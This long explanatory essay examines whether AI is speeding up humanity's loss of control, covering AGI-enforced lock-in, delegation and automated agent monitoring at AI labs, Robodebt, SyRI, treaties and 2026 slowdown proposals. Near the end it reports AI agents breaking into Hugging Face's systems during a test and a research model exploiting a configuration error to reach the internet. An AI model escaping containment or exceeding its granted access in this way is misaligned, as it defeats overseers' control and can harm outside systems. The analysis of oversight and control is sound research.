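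Sceptics can also point out that history has always kept changing, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Past rulers died, could not choose their heirs' values, and faced inventions and invasions they had not foreseen. AI might remove all those causes of change.

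Nobody knows whether history has anything like the friction that stops a roulette ball. Finnveden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect society to settle into a stable state. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering such a state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000. This argument works only if the society can't leave the state once it has entered it.

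### New cases and rivals

Founders cannot write a constitution that covers every case. Suppose that in 2300 a scarce treatment stops people from ageing, and someone asks whether it counts as medical care. The government briefs ten copies of the original AGI in ten different ways, and seven answer yes while three answer no. A majority vote settles the dispute, but the split shows that the founders' values did not determine the answer, and whoever wrote the briefings may have decided it.

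Finnveden and colleagues say that a cautious institution could avoid such dilemmas by choosing an imperfect but safe option and keeping its AGIs away from arguments that made them disagree. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological and social change, so that new cases stopped arising. These measures might keep the institution in power, but they do less to preserve what its founders cared about. For example, founders who wanted medicine to keep improving would not get what they wanted if the institution banned research to protect itself.

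An institution that halts technology also risks being overtaken by its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming that the institution has no serious military or economic competitors. It could then assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022, they estimated that it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching 8 billion people all day would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output at the time. They report that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at the slower rate, the annual bill would be about $19 trillion, still very expensive but no longer impossible. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or leave to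 settle in space.

Becoming dominant may be harder than staying dominant. Finnveden and colleagues think getting powerful countries to agree would be a much bigger obstacle than money. AGI might help, since two countries could design one to enforce a compromise between them. MacAskill adds that each country would need a way to verify that all of the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty. He also thinks an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into overwhelming power, letting one country or alliance dominate without anyone else's consent.

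A commenter on MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values. They might compete until natural selection favoured some values over others, leaving the future as open as evolution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such selection might largely stop if AGIs were equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals. But goals can affect how much an institution spends on competing. An institution that must give its citizens the best possible medical care has less to spend on weapons than a rival with no such duty, and the rival might defeat it unless defence was much easier than attack.

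## Whether AI is speeding up the loss of control

Nobody can yet build an AGI that enforces a constitution, so evidence for the claim that AI is already speeding up the loss of control has to come from what companies, hospitals and governments do today. Writers who make the claim also need to say what is getting faster, because "acceleration" can mean at least three things.

Suppose a hospital hands 10 kinds of decision to software in one year, 15 in the next and 25 in the year after. Its delegation is speeding up, whereas at a steady 10 a year it would only be drifting. The hospital could also lose more control without delegating anything new. It could give its doctors ten minutes instead of a day to object to the software's plan, or let its staff forget how to plan without the software, which would make its earlier delegation harder to reverse.

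| What may be speeding up | What would show it | What might have happened without recent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Each year software takes over more survival decisions than it did the year before | Organisations would have kept automating with older software, as Britain did with donor livers in 2018 |
| Loss of time to respond | Regulators, courts and staff have less and less time between a new use of AI and the harm it can do | Laws would still have lagged behind technology |
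| Loss of reversibility | Each year fewer organisations could do the work themselves at a cost they could bear | Organisations would still have outsourced work and let skills lapse |

A rise in delegation is not evidence that delegation is becoming harder to reverse. A hospital might delegate hundreds of laundry decisions that it could take back the next day, or it might delegate only bed allocation and never regain control of it.

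### How many organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), in November 2025 the Bureau changed its question about AI use. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions". A bakery that wrote its job adverts with a chatbot might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so a chart that combines answers to both questions would show a jump caused by the new wording.

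The share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, as measured by the old survey question (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). As measured by the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports a share of 18% around the end of 2025 and an expected 22% within six months. That increase would be equivalent to growth of about 49% a year, which is slower than 68%, so these figures don't show adoption speeding up. But percentage growth usually slows as a number gets larger, and the change of question makes the two rates hard to compare.

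Other surveys produce much higher figures because their respondents and questions differ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weights the same firms by number of employees, and Columbia SIPA (2026), a public policy school, cites a figure for organisations that use AI in some capacity.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% around the end of 2025 |
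| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same businesses | The same use | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, cited by Allen | Individuals | Generative AI for work | About 41% in November 2025 |
| Figure cited by Columbia SIPA | Organisations | AI in some capacity | 88% |

None of these surveys directly measures delegation. In the Census figures, a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts the same as one that lets software refuse loans.

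*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT report on more than 20 companies, found that employees in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Doctors, for example, checked notes that software had written from a recording of the appointment. One technology company could not predict what a language model would write, so it let the model sort customers' questions but had a simpler program send fixed replies.

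This is more delegation, but most of it is limited. The companies made no significant layoffs linked to AI, and Armstrong and Shah describe most of the changes as incremental. They also note that large, established firms change slowly, and that new competitors built around AI might look very different. Some of the change would have happened anyway. Job adverts for customer service began to fall a year before ChatGPT came out, and companies had already been trying to use older programs to automate many of the tasks they now give to AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps themselves).

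Adoption figures can also exaggerate how much AI is changing. Columbia SIPA cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which companies reported that AI had raised their productivity by only 1.8% in 2025, with even smaller gains when measured against revenue. People are handing ordinary work to software, but no survey shows that they are handing over survival decisions faster each year.

### Delegation inside AI companies

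The people who develop a model at an AI company choose what it will refuse to do and how much testing it needs, and those choices affect every hospital or army that uses it. If AI takes over AI development, people could lose influence over many later decisions at once.

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None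 Fully Autonomous* (2026) still cited the August figure in mid-October.

The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. This is the clearest sign of accelerating delegation, but the index may overstate the change. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all up to that level. Anthropic also did the measuring itself, using internal documents and Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-made work carries risks.

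OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successfully completed agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, up from less than one before June.

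High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and the company says people still set its research priorities. But the share of text is a poor measure of who decides, since a major decision can take only a few words. OpenAI's next target, an automated researcher by March 2028, matters more for human control because Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions.

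People are also delegating some of the checking. Anthropic found that its staff intervened less often when using its coding tool, Claude Code, falling from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This may be because the tool needed less correction, or because staff were paying less attention. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic planned to have software, instead of the user, approve most of the tool's actions by default for many subscribers from 14 August 2026.

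Inside Anthropic, software checks every agent action before it happens, and a second system reviews the records afterwards. Mint reports that the second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records in every thousand. On those figures, the system sends people about one record in every one to two million. No team could read every record, so without automated monitoring Anthropic would have to run far fewer agents or monitor them far less.

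Human review of code has become the slowest step in Anthropic's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic therefore gains more from speeding up review than from writing code faster, which gives it a strong reason to delegate review too. Of the areas with published figures, AI research offers the strongest evidence that AI is accelerating delegation. The change is also easy to attribute to recent AI, because older software could not have done this work.

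### Whether AI progress can feed itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, the research may produce still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if companies added no researchers or computers. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI gained from better algorithms > 1

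The estimated return to research is about 1, meaning that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. The last quantity is about 6.5 when AI is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The middle quantity, the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, must therefore be more than about 15%.

Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points on the index. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. With that figure, the three quantities multiply to about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. At 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. AI can still improve faster for a while as companies buy more computers and hire more people.

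Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the gap larger. But they also think the gain from each point is rising, which an average can hide. If the first eight points had each added 3%, the last eight would have had to add about 15% each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would already be at the threshold.

Estimates of the overall gain vary. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, calculated from the growth in Anthropic's code that the output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic says in its August risk report that research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point.

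The loop could also stall because it lacks something that better AI does not supply, such as computers for experiments or good data. Or AI might improve quickly at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, but slowly at judging less clear-cut matters. The acceleration would then affect hospitals and ministries much less than AI companies.

### How much time people have to respond

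Institutions can run short of time even if AI progress never becomes self-sustaining. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes governance, evaluation and education as struggling to keep pace with AI. It adds that models now take only months to master tests that researchers meant to be hard for years. If a regulator spends 18 months approving a safety test, the test may no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones by the time the rule requiring it takes effect.

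Long delays in regulation predate AI. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968. To show that AI has made things worse, a researcher would have to compare how long harmful uses take to spread with how long institutions take to react, and find that the time available is shrinking. Nobody has published such a comparison across industries.

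AI is spreading slowly, so most institutions have more time to adapt than the progress of the models suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. According to the MIT research covered in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), AI is changing work gradually rather than suddenly, which gives workers longer to adapt. The same researchers estimate that by 2029 AI could complete most of the tasks they studied to a minimally acceptable standard in 80% to 95% of attempts. That is only three years away, which gives a profession that requires ten years of training little time to adjust.

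People can also react quickly to something they can see. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A change in how an insurer's software ranks patients is harder to see, and so harder to protest against. The people who test and regulate AI models probably already have less time than they used to, but there is little evidence yet that the same is true of hospitals, courts or power companies.

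### Whether decisions are becoming harder to take back

The adoption surveys don't measure whether firms could stop using AI, so the evidence on reversibility is indirect. Much of it comes from the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied. Over time, these companies became less willing to build their own AI tools and more likely to buy them. Some AI features also arrived in software the companies already used, so nobody there chose whether to adopt them. If a company never decided to delegate a task, it may not notice that it has stopped practising it.

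Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and OpenAI reports that one team stopped holding its sessions. The team could still restart them because its members know how the systems work, but it might not be able to in ten years if newcomers have only ever asked an agent for help.

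Armstrong and Shah also found that hiring of junior software engineers had slowed, though they could not tell whether AI had caused this or employers were merely anticipating its effects. If the slowdown continues, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check AI's work. A position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warns that people who supervise AI agents may lose skills and become less attentive, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

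However, companies in the MIT study shelved some of the AI tools they tried, and they could probably still do the work without those tools because they had made no significant layoffs. Companies also bought software and let skills lapse long before language models existed, so even a clear loss of reversibility might have little to do with recent AI. A faster loss of reversibility is the kind of acceleration that matters most for permanent loss of control, and it has the weakest evidence. The signs fit a slow loss in some workplaces, but nobody has measured whether it is getting faster.

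### What experts expect

Two large surveys of experts covered these questions, but neither used a random sample. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) collected views on whether people would control important decisions in 2035. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist, doubted that anyone would ever fully automate life-and-death decisions in healthcare. Paul Saffo, a forecaster, expected the people who run the machines to leave everyone else just enough control that they would not notice their captivity.

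Jamais Cascio, another forecaster, thought the most common outcome would be that people choose freely from a list that a machine has drawn up. This is a form of agenda control, the power to decide which options others can choose from. It would not show up in statistics on who makes the final decision, because a doctor who picks one of three patients from a screen would be counted as making the choice even if the software had left a fourth patient off the list.

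Elon University repeated the exercise between December 2025 and February 2026. Anderson and Rainie (2026) report in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that 82% of the experts expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. 56% expected that AI, once that advanced, would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and 45% thought people would then have little or no resilience.

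These percentages are weak evidence of a loss of control. The university invited more than 4,000 experts and 386 took part, perhaps because they were more worried or more enthusiastic than the rest. The question also combines influence and control, although a satnav can influence a driver's route without controlling it. About a quarter of the essay writers who answered a question about language models said that one had helped them write their essays. The canvassing is more useful as a list of informed people's worries, in which loss of human agency came first.

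### How AI could slow the loss

AI could also give people more control, and each way it speeds up the loss of control has a possible remedy. Better forecasts, for example, would give people more time to decide. A hospital that learns on Monday that it will run out of beds on Friday has four days for its doctors to decide which patients to move. If it finds out only an hour beforehand, it may have to accept whatever the software proposes. The extra time helps only if the hospital uses it to consult the doctors, and a rushed manager might still leave the decision to the software.

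AI could make public deliberation easier too. Suppose a health ministry receives 30,000 comments on a proposed rule for allocating beds, and its staff can read 500. A language model could group all 30,000 by the objection they raise, including one from a few dozen kidney patients that the staff would probably have missed. But whoever instructs the model would gain agenda control over the ministry. Publishing the comments would help, because patients' groups could then produce rival summaries with other models. Some experts in Anderson and Rainie's report want local citizens' assemblies to influence how institutions use AI, and such assemblies would need summaries they could check.

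Monitoring is the most developed of these uses. Armstrong and Shah point out that auditors used to check a sample of an organisation's records, whereas AI lets them search all the records for anomalies. Suppose a fault makes an insurer wrongly refuse 40 of 40,000 patients. An auditor who reads 400 files at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the 40. A program that reads every file might flag all 40 along with 800 false alarms. Reading those 840 files herself would take the auditor longer than reading the sample, but she would find the fault. She would need a legal right to see the files, and a program that did not miss the same errors as the insurer's own.

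AI could also help people stay able to take decisions back by teaching them the work. Armstrong and Shah found companies using it to help inexperienced staff perform like experienced ones, and asked whether those staff were learning anything. A new nurse can fill a bed quickly if a program shows her which patient to move first. If she has to make her own choice before seeing the program's choice and an explanation of the difference, the task takes a few minutes longer, but she may learn to do it without the program.

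## Whether people can change the direction of a society

AI could help people notice problems sooner and relearn lost skills, but that matters only if they can then change what their society does. Suppose a country's hospitals use software to allocate beds. People can stop the software, or redirect it by changing which patients it favours. They might also try to choose the long-run result, such as how the country will allocate beds in a hundred years. A court can order the hospitals to switch the software off tomorrow, but to choose the long-run result, people would have to control what later governments, companies and voters do. Even many examples of people stopping algorithms would therefore not show that anyone can choose where a society ends up.

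### Kaczynski's case against control

In the first half of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), which he wrote in prison, Kaczynski makes his fullest case that no society can rationally control its own long-term development. In the second half, he advises revolutionaries on how to bring down the technological system, a cause for which he had already murdered people. Readers can assess the argument in the first half without accepting his remedy.

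One of Kaczynski's reasons is that societies are too complex to predict. Suppose a health ministry's forecast of demand for beds is off by 1%, and the error doubles every two years. After twenty years the error is more than 1,000%, which makes the forecast worthless. But if the ministry counts its patients every two years and starts again from the new figure, the error never exceeds 2%. Kaczynski accepted that short-term control of this kind is sometimes possible. Economists can roughly predict the immediate effects of a rise in interest rates, for example. A weaker version of his point still holds, because each correction serves the aims of whoever is in office that year. A century of good corrections could keep a country out of trouble without bringing it closer to any future its founders intended.

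He called anything that tends to maintain and spread itself, such as a company, a state or a political movement, a "self-propagating system". He also argued that competition removes systems that give up an advantage today for the sake of the distant future. Modern transport and communications let a few such systems span the world, so their failure would be worldwide. He concluded that the technological system would eventually leave the planet dead.

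Competition selects for ruthlessness in some settings, but the argument weakens as the number of competitors falls. If 1,000 of a country's 10,000 bakeries close each year, the closures will soon weed out bad habits. If five powers dominate the world and one falls every fifty years, luck may matter more than habits. Five governments can also negotiate far more easily than 10,000 bakers can. Kaczynski could reply that the last few powers would fight hardest. That is possible, but his theory of natural selection doesn't show it.

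His remaining reason is that nobody speaks for the whole society. People disagree about who should lead and which values should come first, and leaders can't bind their successors. A puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century makes this argument stronger than Kaczynski did. Suppose three equally large parties must choose a policy on advanced AI:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
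|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Ban it | Slow it down | Full speed |
| Party 2 | Slow it down | Full speed | Ban it |
| Party 3 | Full speed | Ban it | Slow it down |

Party 3 thinks a slowdown would restrain only honest companies, so it prefers a ban that inspectors could enforce. Parties 1 and 3 then prefer a ban to a slowdown, parties 1 and 2 prefer a slowdown to full speed, and parties 2 and 3 prefer full speed to a ban. Whatever parliament adopts, there is another option that two-thirds of its members prefer. Any two parties form a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a vote, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. If parliament first chooses between a ban and a slowdown and then puts the winner against full speed, full speed wins. If it first chooses between a slowdown and full speed and then puts the winner against a ban, the ban wins.

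This shows that a society may have no single will to carry out. People can still decide the outcome, since whoever sets the order of the votes has a great deal of influence. When real opinions line up from one extreme to the other, as they often do, the cycle disappears.

Kaczynski's programme depends on people having some influence. He thought a small, determined movement could destroy the technological system, and he advised it to pursue an irreversible change, which nobody would have to maintain. His position is consistent if destroying a system is easier than steering one. But by his own theory, any group that rebuilt its machines after the collapse would overpower the groups that hadn't. In his earlier manifesto, he conceded that industry might return one day and left that problem to the people alive at the time, so he did not claim to be able to choose the long-run result either.

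### How competition selects technologies

Kaczynski's view is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change. In the strong version that Jedlička describes, technology develops by its own logic and dictates how people live. In a weaker version, society also influences technology, but technology has the greater effect. Between these views and those of their critics is Hughes's theory of technological momentum, in which the balance of influence between technology and society shifts as a technology ages.

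Critics of determinism point to cases where users shaped a technology. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied late nineteenth-century bicycles. Young men liked high-wheeled bicycles because they were fast and daring, while women and older riders wanted one that wouldn't throw them over the handlebars. The modern design became standard only after these groups had worked out what a bicycle was for.

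The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both sides can be right at different scales. On this view, people have a lot of choice about the design of a bicycle in one decade and much less about whether industrial societies will have fast, cheap transport. He also proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism:

1. Groups try out different technologies and different ways of organising themselves around them.
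2. Some of these make a group richer or stronger in war.
3. Other groups copy them, or lose trade, territory or independence to those that have them.
4. Over time, the surviving societies come to use similar technologies, whatever their members wanted.

The argument that firms must delegate or fall behind also applies to whole societies. Japan, for example, had few foreign enemies for more than two centuries and let its firearms fall behind Europe's. After American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders bought and built modern weapons as fast as they could, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

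The same example shows the theory's limits, because the pressure on Japan was weak for two hundred years. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. About nine have them today, although many others could have built them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. A defender of Dafoe could answer that countries such as Germany and Japan rely on American protection, so competition never forced them to choose. That is probably right, but it means that governments can use alliances to weaken the competitive pressure that, in Dafoe's theory, leaves them no choice.

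Dafoe did not think his theory made it hopeless to steer technology, and he hoped that a better understanding of determinism would help people do so. Jedlička quotes a similar idea from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, which compares an invention to a door. People decide whether to open it and then whether to walk through.

### What gradual scenarios leave out

In the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of control leads to further losses, which Jedlička calls positive feedback. He accepts much of this description of gradual disempowerment but thinks it leaves out negative feedback, in which a loss provokes people into reversing some of it.

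Negative feedback can make a large difference. Suppose that each year software takes over a fifth of the decisions people still make. After ten years, people make only about 11% of decisions. If public pressure also returns a tenth of the delegated decisions to people each year, their share levels off at a third. But if people's ability to take decisions back shrinks in proportion to their remaining share, that share still falls to zero. Negative feedback therefore protects people only if it stays strong as their share falls. These numbers are invented, and Jedlička offers no measurements, but he describes several ways in which societies might push back.

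One way people can change a society's direction is by reinterpreting what is happening. People act on what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, Jedlička argues that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it. A change in what people believe could therefore alter policy suddenly, even if the software had not changed.

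Belief can turn into organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička also expects conflict between people who depend on AI companies for their income, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", and those who have lost jobs or independence to AI. Feelings could push people towards either camp, because some will become attached to AI companions and others will resent a machine that tells them what to do.

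Countries may also diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and public discussion of it. Disempowerment is therefore more likely to follow several different paths than a single worldwide one. That could make it easier to reverse, because if one country keeps its doctors in charge of hospital beds, other countries could later learn from them or hire them.

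Jedlička is right that a scenario without opponents is incomplete, but resistance often fails. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the mills kept their machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolts easier to suppress. Dafoe's mechanism could also keep countries from diverging, because a cautious country could fall behind until it had to copy the others.

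The existence of many possible futures also doesn't show that people can choose among them. Kaczynski could even use Jedlička's paper to support his claim that societies are too unpredictable to control. To show that people can steer a society, one needs cases in which they wanted a particular change and got it.

### When people expect powerful AI

Jedlička's most original claim is that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists. "Technological singularity" usually means a point at which AI improves so fast that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to that prospect become strong enough to change how AI develops. For example, if voters expect AI to take most jobs by 2040, they might elect a government in 2032 that bans much of the research and so prevents those job losses.

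He doesn't claim that such a reaction would succeed. Governments might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, or companies might ignore the warnings. Gradual disempowerment could also continue for decades before unrest broke out. He acknowledges that he hasn't worked out under what conditions each mechanism would prevail. This makes the idea hard to test, because critics can dismiss any reaction as too small and supporters can say that the real one is still to come.

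### How Robodebt ended

Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful from the start, but it did a lot of harm before people stopped it. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, to work out whether people on benefits owed the government money. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the program often had only the person's yearly income from the tax office, so it divided that equally among 26 fortnights.

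Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The program spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was claiming. She then has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing.

The scheme began in July 2015, although government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year before automation, and afterwards the department started as many as 20,000 a week. By January 2017, people who had received demands were publishing their stories through the #NotMyDebt campaign. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither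 appealed against his rulings nor changed its practice, and few people learned of them because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019. The department cancelled their first client's debt after she sued, which left the court little to decide. The case of Deanna Amato, a local government worker, continued partly because the government had already taken her tax refund. On 19 November, after the scheme had run for more than four years, the department stopped relying on averaging alone. Eight days later the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

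A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this and agreed to repay it. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving demands. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

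Campaigners could stop Robodebt because its formula was simple enough to explain in a newspaper and a law already forbade it. An accurate program whose reasoning nobody could follow would have been harder to stop. Stopping Robodebt also did not settle how Australia would use automation. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the authorities had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers under another partly automated system.

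### How SyRI ended

The Dutch government used a system called *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or SyRI, to look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. A law in force from 2014 let agencies combine 17 kinds of data, including data on work, housing, debts and benefits. A secret model then flagged addresses for investigation. The agencies used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods, and the people it flagged did not normally find out.

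Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union later joined them. Residents protested in Rotterdam, and the city pulled out of its project in 2019. Philip Alston, the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief supporting the challenge. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, because neither citizens nor judges could check how the model worked. The law had been in force for about six years by then, and the government did not appeal.

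SyRI's harm is much harder to count than Robodebt's because the model was secret, so nobody can say how many people it wrongly led investigators to suspect. Dutch newspaper reporting in 2019 found that its projects had uncovered no new fraud, so the country lost little by ending it. The court could act without proof of individual losses because the plaintiffs challenged the secrecy itself.

The judges did not ban the state from combining data to look for fraud, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI". Both cases support the claim that citizens can stop an algorithm, at least in a country with independent courts, a free press and lawyers whom poor people can afford. But the cases are famous because the campaigns succeeded, so they can't show how often such campaigns fail.

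### One treaty that worked and one that failed

Courts have little power over foreign governments, so countries have to rely on agreements to restrain one another. The most successful is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Chemists had warned about these gases in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the gases on the original lists. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by around 2066.

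Several things made phasing out ozone-depleting gases easier than restraining AI. A small number of companies made most of the gases, and they could sell substitutes. Members of the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. In Dafoe's terms, competitive pressure against the treaty was weak because countries lost very little wealth or military power by giving up the gases.

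Even so, nobody chose the long-run result. Many manufacturers switched to gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments had to redirect the industry again with a 2016 agreement to phase down those gases.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention failed. The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, which is evidence that a great power can renounce a weapon. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat for more than a decade. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and attempts to add them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Most countries have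 probably complied, but the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, whose compliance mattered most. Limits on software would be about as hard to verify as limits on a secret laboratory.

### The calls to slow AI down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, it asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned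 to the government because slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

Yet OpenAI twice paused training on its own. During a test that July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. In August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During that pause, it had teams of agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day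 pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Eleven days is about 3% of a year. The pauses show that a company can stop without a rival stopping too, but they caused too little delay to show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole AI industry to slow down. Amodei wanted this because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments. He noted that some forms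 of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, though Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, though he didn't say what those levels should be.

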